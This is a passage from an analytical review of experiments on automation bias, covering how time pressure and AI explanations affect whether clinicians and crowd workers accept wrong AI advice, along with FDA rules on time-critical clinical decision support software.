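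Haduong and Smith conclude that time pressure made people rely on the AI more, and one participant admitted to just going with its decision in the timed cases. The results only partly fit this conclusion. People who simply followed the AI more often would have accepted more of both its right and its wrong advice, but those who read ChatGPT's reasons accepted less of the right advice. They seem to have become worse at telling right advice from wrong, which explanations are supposed to help people do.

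Unlike the time limit, the threat of a deduction made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice. Their accuracy changed little. Clinicians often face a time limit and serious consequences together, a combination the experiment didn't include. They also know far more about their cases than the crowd workers knew about fake reviews, and Haduong and Smith expect experts to respond differently to pressure.

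### Advice that helps more and misleads more

Swaroop and colleagues measured how quickly and accurately people made decisions. In their second experiment, 316 crowd workers spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. It explained each recommendation by naming an intermediate symptom, which participants could check against the rules.

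Some participants saw two timers, one for the whole session and one for the suggested limit of 60 seconds per alien. The second timer turned red when it reached zero, but participants could still answer. Each cell in the table gives the figure for people without timers, then the figure for people with them. A second-best medicine counts as half right. Overreliance is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants followed.

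| | Accuracy | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| AI's advice first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first, then AI's advice | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When people saw the AI's advice first, time pressure significantly increased overreliance but hardly reduced accuracy, because the AI was right often enough that following it was a good way to save time. The advice raised accuracy by 11 points without timers and by 23 points with them. Time pressure made the AI more useful overall, but it also made people more likely to accept the AI's errors, a harm that average accuracy doesn't show.

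The explanations let people check the answer, as Fok and Weld recommend, but overreliance still rose. It might have risen further without them. Swaroop and colleagues could not test this because they had no group that saw recommendations alone.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the timers switched on or off every five minutes. Overreliance was not significantly higher when they were on, perhaps because people who had worked with the timers kept a similar pace without them. If clinicians behave similarly, habits they form on a busy shift could persist when they have time to read an explanation.

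### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

Three reports cover the effect of time pressure on pathologists: *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). They analyse the same 560 AI-assisted estimates from the same 28 participants, so they count as one experiment. Twenty-five participants were pathologists, and more than half of all 28 had over 15 years of experience.

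The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images of stained tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. Participants first worked alone. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images with an AI's estimates, about half of which came from highly accurate cell detections.

In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Rosbach and colleagues chose ten seconds because the fastest person in a pilot test had averaged that time per image. After 7.5 seconds, the image and the AI's panel blurred, but participants could still submit a late answer.

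The AI explained its estimates with a panel showing the cell it was most confident was a tumour cell and the cell it was most confident was not. Participants could also switch on coloured dots that marked every cell the AI had detected. A pathologist could use the dots to look for miscounted cells, but seven and a half seconds is hardly enough time to do so. Every estimate came with this panel, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the explanation.

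AI help significantly reduced errors overall. The table shows the average distance between participants' estimates and the true percentage, in percentage points.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. They counted the cases in which a participant's first estimate was on the correct side of the threshold, but the AI's estimate and the participant's second estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), 19 with the countdown and 19 without it.

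The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those for which the AI was right, so it isn't comparable with the shares of wrong advice that clinicians followed in other experiments. Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI, since a pathologist who estimates 27% one day could easily estimate 23% two weeks later. A group that made both rounds of estimates without the AI would have shown how often this happens. In another 29 cases, participants moved from the wrong side of the threshold to the right side after correct advice. On this measure, the AI may have made more answers wrong than it corrected, even though it reduced the average error.

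Despite the equal counts, time pressure could still raise or lower the rate of automation bias by about four percentage points, if we treat the estimates as independent. When automation bias occurred, the average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but they did not test the difference statistically. With only 19 cases in each condition, the difference has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it could be due to chance.

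There is better evidence that the countdown made participants rely on the AI more in general. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a significant difference, on a scale where 0 means keeping one's own estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Participants also seemed to give the AI's estimate more weight when it was close to their own and wrong in the same direction. An explanation is unlikely to help experts notice an error that they have made too.

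Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown for each image is an artificial form of time pressure. Pathologists' time pressure usually comes from the number of specimens waiting, so they can spend longer on a difficult one.

### Where intensive care physicians looked

Doctors who treat sepsis in intensive care choose doses of fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too much or too little of either can be fatal. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors prescribed both for 16 patients described on a computer. For some patients the doctors had no help. For others they saw what their peers had prescribed, an AI's recommended doses, or those doses with a list of the features that had most influenced the AI's recommendation.

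The AI's recommendation moved the average fluid dose by 90 ml an hour without the explanation and 85 ml an hour with it. The shift in vasopressor dose was the same with and without the explanation. Doctors spent 79 seconds per patient with the recommendation alone and 83 seconds with the explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely.

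Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons. The recommendation may already have persuaded everyone it could, or a list of features may be too simple to persuade anyone. The doctors may also have tired of repetitive, demanding decisions and quickly settled on a rule for whether to use the explanations. Some said the listed features made no physiological sense. Because there is no agreed right dose for these patients, the experiment measured how much the advice influenced doctors, not whether it improved their decisions. If an explanation made doctors follow good advice more and bad advice less, the average shift could also stay the same.

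A later experiment recorded whether physicians looked at the explanations (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*). It put 19 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter who played the nurse. Each physician examined six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they prescribed doses, then saw an AI's recommendation on a large screen, surrounded by four explanations, and could change their prescription. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and the other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

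Physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 for safe advice. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This difference was not clear, and the study was too small to detect a modest one.

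The physicians rejected unsafe advice more often than safe advice, but Nagendran and colleagues found no sign that they did so by studying the explanations. The number of fixations was not clearly related to how far the AI moved a physician's dose, and physicians did not look longer at the explanations they later rated as more useful. They may have needed only a glance at the recommended dose to recognise from their own knowledge that it was dangerous.

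The explanations had little chance to help, though, because they were identical whether the advice for a patient was safe or unsafe, so they could not have revealed the error. The result might be different with explanations that get worse when the advice is wrong, as explanations usually did in Kayser and colleagues' experiment.

Neither intensive care experiment tested a time limit. Physicians in the simulation took more than five minutes per patient, so lack of time probably isn't why they gave the explanations so little extra attention.

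### Overrides in practice

Hospitals could learn from tools already in use by recording when clinicians override the advice and whether they opened the explanation first. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* shows why such records need careful interpretation. It reports that clinicians overrode 14.9% of the diagnoses that a language model labelled "High Confidence", 49.3% of those it labelled "Moderate Transparency" and 73.9% of those it labelled "Minimal Transparency". The last figure doesn't match the reported count of 99 out of 157, which is 63%. The study concludes that clinicians trusted diagnoses more when they were more explainable.

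However, the model assigned the labels itself, based partly on how ambiguous the patient's record was and whether it contained supporting data. Clinicians would probably override more diagnoses in ambiguous cases whatever explanation they saw. To separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of ambiguity, a hospital could randomly hide the explanation in some cases and later check which overrides were right.

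Override rates also depend on workplace rules. Melissa Beebe's hospital made it hard for nurses to override a sepsis alert, so a record of her case would show that she accepted the alert but not that she thought it was wrong. Under such rules, a low override rate is weak evidence that staff find the advice or its explanations convincing.

Clinicians disagree about what they need when they are busy. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, some expected that explanations would relieve mental overload and prompt safety checks. But the junior nurse quoted on this point wanted a tool that would sort through the information and give a clear direction, which is closer to a recommendation than an explanation. A senior nurse thought that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. The experiments on ratings give reason to test these opinions about what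 would help.

### Time-critical software under US rules

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that, to be exempt, the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), sets out how the agency interprets the law.

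According to the training provider CITI Program, the FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions generally fails this condition because clinicians don't have time to review the basis for the advice. The previous guidance, from 2022, excluded such software under a different condition. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* points out that the exclusion had only moved, although some readers thought it had been removed. For example, the FDA still regulates software that predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours.

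The alert that Brown and colleagues tested on nurses and physicians predicted death or transfer to intensive care over the same period. Adding an explanation to an alert of this kind would probably not exempt it from regulation as a device. But the guidance does not define "time-critical", as Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes, so developers can't be sure where the limit lies. If a tool fails the condition, the FDA regulates it as a device rather than banning it.

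For software that seeks the exemption, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the data behind the algorithm, its performance in clinical validation and its known limitations. Clinicians can read this before a shift. The FDA also recommends that the output flag any missing or unusual inputs for the patient, which clinicians need to notice while making the decision. A short warning that a blood test is missing may be more useful then than a list of 20 weighted features.

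The FDA's position is a legal judgement rather than an experimental finding. Haduong and Smith's results give it some support, since written reasons lost their advantage under a 30-second limit. However, their participants were not clinicians and had little knowledge with which to check the reasons.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gave clinicians the same wrong advice with and without an explanation, both under time pressure and without it. An experiment would need all four combinations to show whether time pressure changes the value of an explanation.

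Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose that clinicians without explanations follow 30% of wrong advice when they have plenty of time and 40% when they are rushed, and that an explanation prevents the increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, researchers would need about 680 independent judgements of wrong advice in each of the four conditions, or about 2,700 in all. If the tool were wrong in one case in ten, clinicians would have to assess about 27,000 cases. Researchers could reduce the number of cases by having each clinician work in all four conditions or by including more errors, although frequent errors could make clinicians more suspicious than they would be at work.

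Time pressure should come from a realistic workload, such as a list of patients to finish by the end of a session, instead of a countdown for each case. Clinicians could then choose which explanations to read, and researchers could record whether the clinicians spent their limited time on the cases the tool got wrong.
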